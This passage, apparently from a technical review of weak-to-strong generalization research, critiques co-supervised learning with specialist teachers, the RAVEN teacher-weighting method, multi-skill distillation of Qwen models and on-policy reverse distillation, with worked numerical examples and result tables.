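Sampling error is a minor concern. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about half a percentage point, or about 2 points of PGR when the gap is 0.24. However, all three seeds use the same trained teachers in the released code, so the runs don't show how much the result would vary with newly trained teachers. A mistake in the plotting script also puts the error bar from the single-teacher runs on every bar.

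### What oracle routing gives away

The oracle result overstates how much the specialists know. The oracle chooses a specialist for each ImageNet picture by looking up the correct class, so its choice reveals which set of classes contains the answer. A random guess among all 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. Narrowing the guess to the correct eighth, or 125 classes, raises this to 0.8%, even though the guesser has learned nothing about the images.

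The extreme case is 1,000 specialists with one class each. The oracle would send every goldfish picture to the goldfish specialist, whose only possible answer is "goldfish", so every label would be correct even if the specialists didn't use the pictures at all. Liu and Alahi note that accuracy was still rising at eight specialists and suggest that more could improve it further. But with oracle routing, adding specialists must eventually bring accuracy to 100%, however poor the specialists are.

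Without training any specialists, one could find out how much of the 0.15 might come from this leak by giving the generalist the same hint and taking its highest-ranked class within the correct set. Suppose the generalist ranks the correct class first for 50% of images, second for 12% and third for 6%. With m sets of randomly chosen classes, a correct class in second place is chosen if the class above it is in another set, which has a probability of about 1 − 1/m. One in third place is chosen if both classes above it are in other sets, which has a probability of about (1 − 1/m)². The table ignores images where the correct class ranks fourth or lower.

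| Sets | Classes per set | Random guess within the right set | Generalist restricted to the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.2% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 250 | 0.4% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 125 | 0.8% | 65.1% |

In this example, the hint alone produces a gain of 0.15. The true effect is probably smaller, because the ImageNet list keeps many similar animals together, so the class that beats the correct one will often be in the same set. Still, the leak could easily account for a large part of the measured gain.

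Learned routing does not use the correct class, so its gain of 0.10 does not come from a leak. However, the student's guess provides the same hint less reliably. If the student is good at picking the right set, a generalist restricted to the set containing the student's guess would also label more images correctly than an unrestricted one. Liu and Alahi did not make this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 0.10 depends on having specialists.

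Using information that narrows down the possible answers can be legitimate. For example, hospital staff know that a scan shows a knee before anyone interprets it, and this rules out heart disease. The improvement in the labels would be real in that case, but a generalist could use the same information.

### Visual styles on DomainNet

DomainNet has pictures of 345 kinds of objects. At first, one specialist covered clip art, quick drawings and sketches, while another covered infographics, paintings and photographs. Each style then got its own specialist. Liu and Alahi used 80,000 images to train the student and another 20,000 to test it.

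Dividing the work by style largely avoids the leak. A sketch can show any of the 345 objects, so a random guess is right about 0.3% of the time whether or not the style is known. The style could still be a weak clue if some objects are more common in some styles. Otherwise, a specialist can only produce better labels by recognizing objects better.

Using six specialists and filtering instead of the single teacher raised PGR by 17 points with hard labels and 14 points with soft labels. This is stronger evidence for specialization than the ImageNet result, though the gains are similar. It also shows that the method can work when the student's guess does not determine the specialist.

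The improvement from two to six specialists was especially large when the labels were filtered. Liu and Alahi attribute this to the additional specialists improving the labels and also giving the filter more information for finding bad ones. The split into two may also have been too crude to help much. A specialist for infographics, paintings and photographs still has to cover very different pictures, and most of the specialization happens only when each style gets its own specialist.

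If the filter works better with more specialists, the total gain can't be neatly divided between the filter and the specialists. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that PGR is 40% with one teacher, 44% with one teacher and the filter, 46% with six specialists, and 57% with six specialists and the filter. The specialists add 6 points without the filter and 13 with it, while the filter adds 4 points with one teacher and 11 with six specialists. A study should therefore report all four results instead of just the first and last.

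Liu and Alahi report the accuracy of oracle routing only for ImageNet. It would have been more informative for DomainNet, where the oracle could use the style labels without revealing the answer. Without that result, we don't know how often the method chose the right specialist or how much perfect routing could have improved the student. The released code doesn't settle this either, because it has no script for the DomainNet experiment.

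### Would more generalists or more training do as well?

Both experiments compare the specialists only with one generalist, not with an equal number of generalists, a vote among the teachers, or random assignment of inputs to specialists. The results therefore show that the whole procedure beats ordinary training with one weak teacher, but not how much of the gain comes from specialization.

Voting and random assignment would be poor tests on ImageNet. Specialists with separate classes never give the same label, so every vote would be a tie, and random assignment would pick the right specialist out of eight only an eighth of the time. Taking the label from the most confident specialist would be a better test. If that worked as well as using the student's guess, the guess would not be contributing much to the routing.

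Both tests would be more useful on DomainNet, where every specialist can name every object. A painting specialist may label many sketches correctly, so even randomly assigned specialists could produce decent labels. If random assignment gave the student most of the 17 points, choosing the right specialist would matter much less than the method assumes.

Eight generalists built like the teachers in these experiments would probably add little. Training only a linear head on fixed features with the standard classification loss leaves no separate local optima, so eight heads trained on the same data from different starting points would move toward essentially the same classifier. They would make mostly the same mistakes, and combining them would correct few. Having more teachers is therefore a less likely explanation here than it would be for teachers that differ more.

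Several generalist teachers could rival a team of specialists if the generalists were more varied. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses an ensemble of weak models to imitate the variety of human opinions and a Bayesian method to estimate how much to trust the labels. It reports positive results on text classification and generation. A team of specialists would need to beat an ensemble like this before we could credit the team's success to the division of labor.

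The amount of training may be a bigger problem for the ImageNet result. In the released scripts, every teacher trains for 1,000 batches of 256 images, whether it covers all the classes or an eighth of them. The generalist therefore trains on about 256 images per class, while each of the eight specialists trains on about 2,048 per class, with some images repeated. Together, the specialists use eight times as much computation as the generalist.

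These scripts stop after about a fifth of an epoch, whereas the paper describes a full one, so the published runs may have differed. But if all the teachers trained for the same number of steps, the eightfold difference per class remains, and the specialists might be better partly because the generalist's training ended too early. This is plausible because in Liu and Alahi's preliminary test, training a single teacher for longer was enough to raise PGR.

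The obvious comparison would be a generalist trained for eight times as many steps, which would take little compute because only a linear head has to be trained. It could also use the same filter. If the student then recovered nearly as much of the gap as it does with specialists, there would be little reason to divide the classes among them. If a large difference remained, the case for specialists would be much stronger.

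Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition, which they chose because it needs little computation. They leave open whether the results carry over to language understanding, text generation or reward modeling. Reward modeling would be an especially useful test because Burns and colleagues recovered so little of the gap there. But reward modeling has only two possible answers, so the method would need a different filter, and the specialists would have to divide the work by subject instead of by class. Another group later retested co-supervised learning in its work on RAVEN, a method that learns one trust weight per teacher.

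## RAVEN, which learns one trust weight per teacher

RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) learns one weight for each teacher while training the student. Each weight applies to every input, whereas co-supervised learning chooses a teacher separately for each input. Jeon and colleagues designed RAVEN for teachers who must label data unlike their training data, such as a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. When they retested co-supervised learning under these conditions, it did much worse than in Liu and Alahi's experiments.

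Most of RAVEN's teachers are generalist copies of one network, so the results also show how well several generalists can perform without dividing the work.

### When the data are new to the teachers

Weak-to-strong experiments usually draw the teacher's and the student's training data from the same source. Jeon and colleagues used two different sources. They trained the teachers on correctly labeled data from the first and had them label data from the second. They then trained the student on those labels and tested it on other examples from the second source.

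The first test used a single AlexNet teacher and ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and frost. Averaged over two setups, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 corruptions, meaning the student did worse than its teacher. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions in the first setup, which used AlexNet as published, and for 14 in the second, which used a retrained final layer. Several of the 11 averages are barely below zero, and the negative PGR for fog in the second setup contradicts the reported accuracies, which put the student slightly ahead. Still, in the first setup, the student recovered 74% of the gap on uncorrupted photographs but less than 10% on 16 of the 19 corruptions.

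The labels were often too inaccurate to help much. AlexNet correctly labeled only about 5% of the pictures with Gaussian noise, while a student trained on correct labels reached 40%. On badly corrupted pictures, RAVEN mostly kept the student from getting worse. It reduced the number of negative scores in the second setup from 14 to 2, but 8 of its 17 positive scores were below 1%.

The teachers' accuracies also differ more on unfamiliar data. In the wildlife experiment described below, they were within about 2 percentage points of each other on familiar data, but had a standard deviation of 6.6 points at new camera sites. Choosing among the teachers is therefore worthwhile, but a test on familiar data would not show which one to choose.

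A shift in the mix of familiar inputs may also cause problems. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which some groups are rare, so a model can rely on a misleading cue instead of the real one. Rather than add teachers, they first run ordinary weak-to-strong training, then train the student again on the examples it is most confident about. This consistently improved results in their tests.

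### How the weights learn

Let f_i(x) be the class probabilities that teacher i gives for input x, f_s(x) the student's probabilities, and θ_i the weight of teacher i. With M teachers, RAVEN minimizes the loss

L = CE( f_s(x), Σ over i of θ_i · f_i(x) ), where θ_1 + … + θ_M = 1

The label is the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives high probability to the classes that the label favors. Training alternates between adjusting the student to fit the label and adjusting the trust weights to fit the student. The teachers never change. The trust weights all start at 1/M, and training rescales them to add up to 1 after each update.

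Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so for a fixed student the loss equals θ_1·C_1 + … + θ_M·C_M, where C_i is the average cross-entropy between teacher i's labels and the student's predictions. Lowering the loss means moving weight toward the teacher with the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose three teachers have equal weights and cross-entropies of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A gradient step of size 0.1 followed by rescaling changes their weights from 0.333 each to 0.365, 0.333 and 0.302. If the student stayed fixed, the first teacher would eventually get almost all the weight.

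RAVEN thus relies on teacher-student agreement, as co-supervised learning does, but averages it over the whole data set. This measure favors confident teachers. Suppose the student gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf". A teacher with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while a teacher who is certain of "dog" has a loss of 0.36.

Training can also take the shortcut of trusting whichever teacher already resembles the student. Early in training, the student's classifier is poor, so the resemblance means little. The rescaling can make this worse and make an early lead permanent, because a teacher's weight grows whenever its share of the total weight is larger than its share of the total loss. For example, a teacher with a weight of 0.6 and a loss of 1.1 keeps gaining weight at the expense of one with a weight of 0.4 and a loss of 1.0, even though it agrees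 less with the student.

RAVEN counters the shortcut with a warm-up. For the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, the student trains only on examples where all the teachers predict the same class, and the weights stay equal. After that, it trains on all the examples and the weights begin to change. Imperfect teachers who agree are usually right. If three teachers are each right half the time and make independent errors spread over nine wrong classes, they all agree on about 13% of examples and are right on 99% of those. Copies of one network share many mistakes, so their accuracy when they agree would be lower.

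The warm-up would not work for specialists with separate classes, because they never predict the same class. A single weight per teacher would also suit them badly, since a teacher that knows an eighth of the classes should be trusted fully on inputs from those classes and not at all on the rest.

### Results on shifted images

The main comparison used three image data sets. iWildCam has photographs of animals from automatic cameras, with a shift to new camera sites. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumor, with a shift to a new hospital. FMoW has satellite images of buildings and land, with a shift to later years. The teachers were AlexNet models and the student was the larger DINO model.

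Jeon and colleagues compared RAVEN with two other ways of combining teachers. The equal-weight ensemble averages the teachers' probabilities. The Bayesian ensemble, from *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, treats the teachers' labels as a small sample from a wider range of opinions. The student trained this way outputs a positive number for each class. The proportions give the class probabilities and the total gives the amount of evidence, so 80 and 20 give the same probabilities as 8 and 2 but with more certainty. Training raises the numbers for classes that the teachers favor and penalizes misplaced certainty. The teachers' weights are set in advance.

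The table gives PGR in percent. The equal-weight ensemble had three teachers. Co-supervised learning and RAVEN had five for Camelyon17 and seven for the other data sets.

| Data | One teacher | Equal weights | Co-supervised | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 4.21 | 9.73 | 10.03 | 22.14 |
| Camelyon17 | 2.47 | 17.13 | 14.13 | 21.48 |
| FMoW | −1.26 | 4.31 | 13.24 | 14.06 |
| Average of the three | 1.80 | 10.39 | 12.47 | 19.27 |
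| ImageNet, no shift | 60.97 | 62.02 | 69.54 | 68.60 |

With only three teachers, RAVEN's average on the shifted data was 16.09, so it led even without the additional ones.

These scores make co-supervised learning look better than it is. For methods with several teachers, Jeon and colleagues measured PGR from the teachers' average accuracy, so weaker teachers give a lower starting point. On FMoW, the reported scores imply that the specialists averaged about 24% and RAVEN's teachers about 27%. The two methods therefore have almost equal PGR there, although the student reached 28.7% accuracy with co-supervised learning and 31.9% with RAVEN. If we measure every method from the average generalist in the main comparison, the average PGR is about 10.7 for equal weights, 9.8 for co-supervised learning and 20.3 for RAVEN. By this measure, co-supervised learning with five or seven specialists did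 no better than weighting three generalists equally.

On ordinary ImageNet, co-supervised learning had the highest score, but the two students' accuracies were only a quarter of a percentage point apart. Training with a single teacher also came close, with a PGR of 68.12 when the student learned partly from its own guesses, as Burns and colleagues had proposed. Specialists beat plain single-teacher training by 8.6 points, compared with more than 15 in the original experiment, but beat the best single-teacher method by only 1.4 points.

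The Bayesian ensemble did badly in several of these tests, with a PGR of −23.99 on ImageNet. It did better in its creators' experiment, where five different language models taught a stronger one to judge answers to science questions, and the method recovered 83% of the gap against 75% for equal weights. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, so the poor scores could come from their adaptation as well as from the method itself. The original researchers had to rescale the penalty on misplaced certainty for text generation because it became too large with many possible outputs, and something similar may have happened with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

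### Which co-supervised learning was it?

The same caution applies to co-supervised learning. For the shifted data, Jeon and colleagues adapted the version that Liu and Alahi had used for the visual styles of DomainNet. They kept the progression from a generalist to narrower specialists, halving the number of domains per teacher at each level, and still chose among teachers by their agreement with the student. In describing the retest, they don't mention a filter for doubtful labels, although filtering had improved every result in the original experiments.

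A bigger difference is that none of the iWildCam specialists covered the new data. In DomainNet, a sketch specialist labeled sketches, whereas in iWildCam a specialist for certain camera sites labeled photographs from other sites, so the routing had no right specialist to choose. A teacher trained on a quarter of the sites may be little more than a generalist with less data. This is a fair test of robustness, since real experts also meet unfamiliar cases, but it gives little evidence of how well specialists teach within their own fields.

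### Teachers from different hospitals, sites and periods

In a further test, every method with several teachers used teachers trained on different camera sites, hospitals or periods, again with seven, five and seven teachers respectively. The last four columns show PGR in percent.

| Data | Average teacher accuracy | Equal weights | Bayesian | Co-supervised | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 53.80% | 3.4 | 5.4 | −15.7 | 5.4 |
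| Camelyon17 | 67.04% | 6.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| FMoW | 21.35% | 6.60 | 5.36 | 7.60 | 11.58 |
| Average | 47.40% | 5.46 | 7.76 | 1.05 | 10.49 |

Co-supervised learning's average PGR fell from 12.47 in the main comparison to 1.05 here, mostly because of iWildCam. It beat equal weights on the other two data sets. On iWildCam, its PGR fell mainly because the teachers were better and the student didn't benefit. The teachers' average accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 43.8% for the generalists in the main comparison, while the student's accuracy was 47.4%, only 2.4 points lower than in that comparison. Measured from 43.8%, the student's PGR would be about 7 instead of −15.7.

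Oddly, teachers trained on fewer sites did better at new ones. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that some camera sites in iWildCam are strongly associated with certain labels, and that validation results only weakly predict test results. A teacher may therefore do well at new sites partly because the animals common there were also common at its own sites.

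Poor routing is probably not the main reason for the student's failure either. A student with a single teacher also scored well below the teachers' average, at 48.4%. Only the three methods that combine several teachers' labels for each input beat that average. Co-supervised learning takes each label from one specialist, so it cannot use one teacher's answers to offset another's mistakes.

RAVEN allows a comparison of specialists with an equal number of generalists, which the original co-supervised experiments did not include. The table shows the accuracy of RAVEN's student.

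| Data | Taught by generalists | Taught by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| FMoW | 31.9% | 26.0% |

Specialists were slightly better on one data set and worse on two. So for data outside every teacher's specialty, it seems better to train each teacher on all the training data. This result doesn't show what happens when some teachers specialize in the domain.

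### Text and preferences

In text classification, the results for co-supervised learning varied even more. One task was to predict the rating in an Amazon review by an unfamiliar reviewer. In another, teachers trained on questions from Indian medical exams labeled questions from American ones. Methods with several teachers used three each. The "gap" column is the difference in accuracy between the teacher and the ceiling, and the other columns show PGR in percent.

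| Task and student | Gap | One teacher | Equal weights | Co-supervised | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 points | 10.88 | 6.95 | 44.77 | 74.56 |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 points | 30.35 | 29.15 | 28.32 | 85.88 |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5-14B | 9.3 points | 49.70 | 44.80 | 49.80 | 53.60 |
| Medicine, Meditron-7B | 1.9 points | 17.90 | −2.60 | −23.20 | 42.60 |
| Medicine, Meditron-70B | 10.7 points | 17.50 | 3.60 | −4.50 | 19.00 |

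The −23.20 amounts to only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The medical teacher was right 25.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the student could learn almost nothing from it. The 44.77 is more meaningful, since the student gained 1.8 points over its teachers and the runs varied little. But co-supervised learning did only about as well as a single teacher with the Qwen students, and it also failed to beat a single teacher when the reviews came from the same distribution as the teachers' data. Reviewers may be a poor basis for specialization, because a teacher trained on one group's product ratings learns little that a generalist would not.

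In all eight further pairings of teacher and student models, co-supervised learning scored below ordinary training with one teacher and RAVEN scored above it, with results averaged over the classification tasks. RAVEN's lead ranged from 0.3 to more than 12 points of PGR.

RAVEN can also train a chatbot on preferences. The teachers are then reward models, which score two answers to the same prompt, and the student learns to favor the answer with the higher score. The usual training loss doesn't include the teachers' weights, so Jeon and colleagues changed it to depend on how strongly the weighted teachers prefer one answer. In one test, teachers trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. The student recovered 21.79% of the gap with one teacher, 40.64% with three equally weighted teachers and 58.94% with RAVEN. GPT-4o judged the answers, so these results measure agreement with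 its harmlessness judgments. Jeon and colleagues left co-supervised learning out of this test because they considered it unsuitable.

### Where RAVEN's gain comes from

Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes on the three shifted image data sets.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 46.78% | 1.80 |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 49.76% | 10.39 |
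| Equal weights with warm-up | 50.51% | 10.67 |
| Learned weights without warm-up | 51.37% | 14.28 |
| Learned weights with warm-up | 51.97% | 16.09 |

Using three teachers instead of one accounts for 8.6 of the 14.3 points, learning the weights for 3.9, and the warm-up for 1.8. These contributions differ between data sets. On Camelyon17, equal weights with the warm-up produced a slightly more accurate student than the full method.

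Keeping the weights fixed during the warm-up also matters. When they could change from the start, the average fell to 12.85, below the result with no warm-up. This is probably because the teachers all name the same class on the warm-up examples and so differ mainly in confidence. Camelyon17 was again an exception, with this variant scoring highest there.

By the end of training, the highest weight usually belonged to the teacher who was most accurate on the new data. For comparison, Jeon and colleagues trained a student on the labels of the most accurate of the three teachers alone, which required correct labels to identify. The student's average PGR was 15.00, about a point below RAVEN's, so most of what RAVEN achieves could come from finding one good teacher. A small set of correct labels might be enough to find one. With 400 of them, the standard error of a teacher's measured accuracy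 is at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between teachers on iWildCam.

Jeon and colleagues offer an explanation for why the best teacher should get the most weight even when nobody checks the answers. The weights start equal, so the student first learns the teachers' average prediction. They assume that this average usually favors the same class as the best teacher, which is also more confident. The best teacher then agrees most with the student and gains weight, which moves the student closer to that teacher.

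The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If two teachers share their mistakes and a third is better but different, the average opinion is closer to theirs, and the third loses weight unless the student's pre-training corrects the shared mistakes. The failures fit this pattern. In runs where the highest weight went to the wrong teacher, the teachers' accuracies varied more, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points instead of 7.1 on iWildCam and 6.9 instead of 3.4 on Camelyon17. When one teacher is much better than the others, the average opinion may look less like that teacher's. Specialists are an extreme case, since the one who knows the answer is usually in the minority. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the best weights can differ even when the unlabeled data are identical, so no method can fully solve this problem with unlabeled data alone.

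### One weight per teacher or one per example?

Jeon and colleagues also tried a separate weight for every teacher on every training example. This scheme could reproduce one weight per teacher by keeping each teacher's weight the same across examples, but average PGR fell from 16.09 to 11.73. They suggest this is because so many weights are hard to optimize.

A rough calculation supports them. A shared weight changes with every batch, while an example's own weights change only when that example comes up. Suppose there are 10,000 examples in batches of 100, and training goes through them 100 times. A shared weight gets 10,000 updates. An example's own weight gets 100, each a hundredth as large if the loss is averaged over the batch. Suppose also that two teachers' losses differ by 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, the highest the researchers tried for RAVEN's image weights. The example's weights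 would then move by about 0.001 in total.

The weights would therefore stay nearly equal, and the results suggest they did. Students with a weight per example reached 49.3% on iWildCam, 73.5% on Camelyon17 and 27.6% on FMoW, while students with equal weights and the same warm-up reached 49.8%, 74.1% and 27.7%. The experiment may have compared learned weights with nearly equal ones, which would tell us little about fine-grained routing.

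A gate avoids the problem by calculating the weights from the input, so that every example helps to train the same parameters. *Adaptive Multi-Teacher Multi-level Knowledge Distillation* (2021) used this approach to train a student network on the outputs of several teachers, calculating each teacher's weight from a learned description of the teacher and the student's representation of the image. Jeon and colleagues tested a variant of RAVEN in which a small network sets the weights. The size of that network suggests that it uses the student's image features. The variant's accuracy was within half a point of ordinary RAVEN's on all three data sets, so making the weights depend on the input did not help, though it seems to do no harm.

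That may be because the teachers differed only by random seed. Different copies did best at different camera sites, so a gate could exploit some differences between them, but specialists would differ much more. With two teachers, the choice between them affects accuracy only on disputed examples, which exactly one teacher gets right. Choosing a teacher for each example beats always using the better teacher if it gets more of the disputed examples right.

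Suppose two generalists are right 55% and 45% of the time and their errors are independent. The better one is right on 60% of the disputed examples, so routing helps only if it is right on more than 60% of them. Perfect routing would raise label accuracy from 55% to 75%. Now suppose two specialists are each right on 80% of their own half of the inputs and 10% of the other half. Each is right 45% of the time overall and on half of the disputed examples, so routing helps if it is right on more than 50% of them. Perfect routing would raise label accuracy from 45% to 82%. A single weight per teacher cannot capture this gain, because neither specialist is better overall.

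Fine-grained routing still needs evidence about individual examples. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues get this evidence from correctly labeled data of a related kind. On unfamiliar sets of questions, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time for general knowledge and about 83% for math. RAVEN's setting also has such labeled data, because the teachers learned from it. The trust functions have not been tested on photographs from a new camera or tissue from a new hospital, where they may be less reliable.

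If the domains are known, a compromise would be to learn one weight per teacher and domain. Each weight could then be fitted to many examples, and a specialist could count for more in its own field. The agreement signal could still mislead, since generalists that share a mistake could outweigh the specialist within a domain, as they can across the whole data set.

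## Language models taught one skill at a time by smaller specialists

Routing is easy when every training question is labeled with the skill it tests, because the question can go to the specialist in that skill. Two groups of researchers have taught larger language models this way. Their experiments show how much a student gains from smaller specialists when every question reaches the right one, but they show little about routing.

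### Eight skills from eight teachers

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) used Qwen-1.5, a family of language models of different sizes. They chose eight data sets, each representing one skill: math word problems (GSM8K), reasoning about time (MC-TACO), robot planning (SCAN), fact-checking (CREAK), commonsense (ECQA), logical inference (e-SNLI), factual questions (OpenBookQA) and science (SciQ).

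As in the original weak-to-strong experiment, a weak model learned each skill from correct answers and then answered fresh questions. A single student trained on the weak models' answers for all eight skills. In the main experiments, models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters taught students with 1.8, 4 and 7 billion.

The student beat its teachers' average in every pairing. It also did about as well as eight separate students that had each learned one skill, so combining the skills in one model did little harm but brought no benefit.

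Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the skills affect one another. They replaced the math teacher's answers with those of a smaller model, and in another run they did the same for commonsense and logical inference together. They also tried leaving these skills out of the training data. In each case, the student's scores on the remaining skills barely changed. The quality of a specialist thus seems to affect only the skill it teaches.

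The evidence for independence is limited. The tests weakened or removed only three of the eight skills, and the 4-billion-parameter student scored only about 3% on robot planning, so that skill had little room to get worse. Independence may also depend on the kind of training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies teachers that score a student's own answers and examines how each teacher's abilities carry over to domains outside its specialty.

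Zhou and colleagues did not test a single weak teacher trained on all eight skills, but their results give some reason to think it would do well. If a student can learn eight skills together as well as separately, a weak model may too, and it would then label the questions about as accurately as eight specialists. Small models may have more trouble combining skills than large ones, though, so this needs a direct test.

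### Training on the student's own answers

After training on the weak answers, the student was right more often than its teachers. Zhou and colleagues therefore had it answer the same questions and trained a second student on those answers. The second student did worse than the first, even though its training answers were more accurate. Training on a mixture of the weak answers and the student's own worked better than training on the student's answers alone, but no better than training on the weak answers alone.

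Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training the student on its own answers mostly reinforces the answers it already favors, including the wrong ones. This fits what Burns and colleagues found about easily reproduced errors, since a student's own errors are the easiest for it to reproduce. The weak models' answers contain more errors, but some are correct where the student is wrong.

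A student's own answers can still be useful. Lang et al. and Burns et al. both got better results by using some of them alongside the teacher's labels. Replacing every label with the student's answer is cruder, because it discards everything the teachers knew and the student didn't.

Zhou and colleagues found that the student did better when they trained it only on the weak teachers' correct answers than when they also included some or all of the wrong ones. They identified the mistakes using known correct answers, so a practical method needs another way to find them.

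### Selecting answers with a reward model

Their method looks for good weak answers by comparing the teachers with the student:

1. Train the student on all the weak answers, then have it answer the same questions.
2. Separate the questions on which student and teacher agree from those on which they differ.
3. Train a reward model, here a classifier the size of the student, to accept the agreed answers and reject the student's answers to the disputed questions.
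4. Apply the reward model to all the weak answers and keep those it accepts.
5. Train a student on all the weak answers first, then on the selected ones.

In the third step, many of the answers that the reward model learns to reject are correct, because the student is right more often than the teacher on disputed questions. Zhou and colleagues chose these answers as negative examples because they want training data that differ from what the student would produce anyway. The positive examples include mistakes that the teacher and student share, which the filters in co-supervised learning also let through.

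The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the eight skills. "Three examples" is the student's accuracy before training, with three correctly answered questions in its prompt. "Random selection" uses as many weak answers as the reward model selected.

| Teacher | Student | Three examples | All weak answers | Random selection | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8B | 45.9 | 56.1 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
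| 1.8B | 4B | 58.4 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 69.1 |
| 4B | 7B | 70.0 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 77.1 |

The reward model added 3.1 points for the smallest pair but only about 1 point for the other two. With the smallest teacher, PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%. In later tests with teachers of up to 32 billion parameters and students of up to 72 billion, the method still recovered more than 30% of the gap.

The lead over random selection is larger, at 2.8 to 6.7 points, but the comparison may be unfair because the students trained with random selection may not have started with a round of training on all the weak answers. They did worse than students trained on all the weak answers, which would be surprising if they had started with that round. Zhou and colleagues found that the first round helps their own method, so it may account for part of the lead.

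The first round may also protect against a side effect of selection. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that simply filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. This may happen because teachers fail mostly on hard questions, so removing their mistakes also removes those questions.

### Matching a teacher token by token

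Zhou and colleagues trained their student on finished answers written by the teachers. A student trained this way gets no practice continuing from its own words, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers while the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word).

Let x be a question, y the student's answer, and s_t the question together with the answer up to token t. The student gives each possible next token a probability π_θ, and the teacher gives it a probability π_T. The loss is

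L(θ) = E[ Σ over t of KL( π_θ(· | s_t) ‖ π_T(· | s_t) ) ]

E is the average over questions and over the answers that the student writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over v of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the student minimizes it by reproducing the teacher's probabilities at every step. This is useful if the teacher is better than the student, but not if the student could do better than the teacher.

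Suppose there are only two plausible next tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.6. A student that also gives it 0.6 has a loss of zero. The loss rises as the student improves on its teacher, reaching 0.09 when the student gives the right token 0.8 and 0.51 when it is certain of that token.

With several teachers, π_T becomes the distribution of the specialist for the question's domain. *Motif 3* (2026) uses this method with seven specialists. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), each specialist is a copy of the student trained further in one skill. Matching such specialists is a reasonable goal because they are as large as the student, but it is less reasonable when the specialists are smaller.

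A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code. It can give the student a better target than a weak teacher can. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the student writes several answers to a question, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. Suppose three of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is then 0.375. Each token's advantage is its answer's score minus this average, which is 0.625 for tokens in correct answers and −0.375 for tokens in wrong ones.

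This does not limit the student to its teacher's level, but it can be slow. One score covers thousands of tokens, and the student learns nothing from a question when all eight answers get the same score. Adding the matching loss gives feedback on every token, but it again pushes the student to imitate the weak teacher.

### Borrowing only a direction from the teacher

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the weak teacher to speed up reinforcement learning without training the student to match it. They look at how the teacher changed during its own training instead of at its final answers. Suppose training raised the teacher's probability for a good token from 0.1 to 0.3, and the student already gives that token 0.5. Matching the teacher would lower the student's probability to 0.3, even though training had raised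 the teacher's.

The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Let A_t be the advantage of token t. The verifier-driven gradient is the change in the student's logits that reinforcement learning calls for at that token:

g_t = A_t · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

Next, the method runs two versions of the teacher on the same text, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after it. It subtracts the earlier logits from the later ones and centers the result, which means subtracting the average so that the entries add up to zero. Centering loses nothing, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If z_T and z_ref are the later and earlier logits, then

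Δ_t = centered( z_T − z_ref ) and d_t = Δ_t / ‖Δ_t‖

The vector d_t has length 1, so it keeps the direction of the teacher's change but not its size. The method then measures how much of the student's gradient lies along this direction, u_t = d_t · g_t, and enlarges that part:

g̃_t = (1 + λ) · u_t · d_t + g_t^⊥

Here g_t^⊥ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to d_t, which does not change. The constant λ is usually 0.5, so the part along the teacher's direction becomes 50% larger.

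Suppose, for example, that there are three possible tokens, A, B and C, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It writes A, the answer is correct, and the advantage is 1. The gradient with respect to the logits is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C. Suppose also that the teacher's training raised A's logit by 1, lowered B's by 1 and left C's unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
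|---|---|---|---|
| Student's gradient | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Part along the teacher's direction | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Remaining part | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| New gradient | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the example has only two dimensions. The gradient's components along the teacher's direction and at right angles to it change from (0.57, 0.24) to (0.85, 0.24). The student now shifts probability from B to A more quickly, while the push against C is unchanged.

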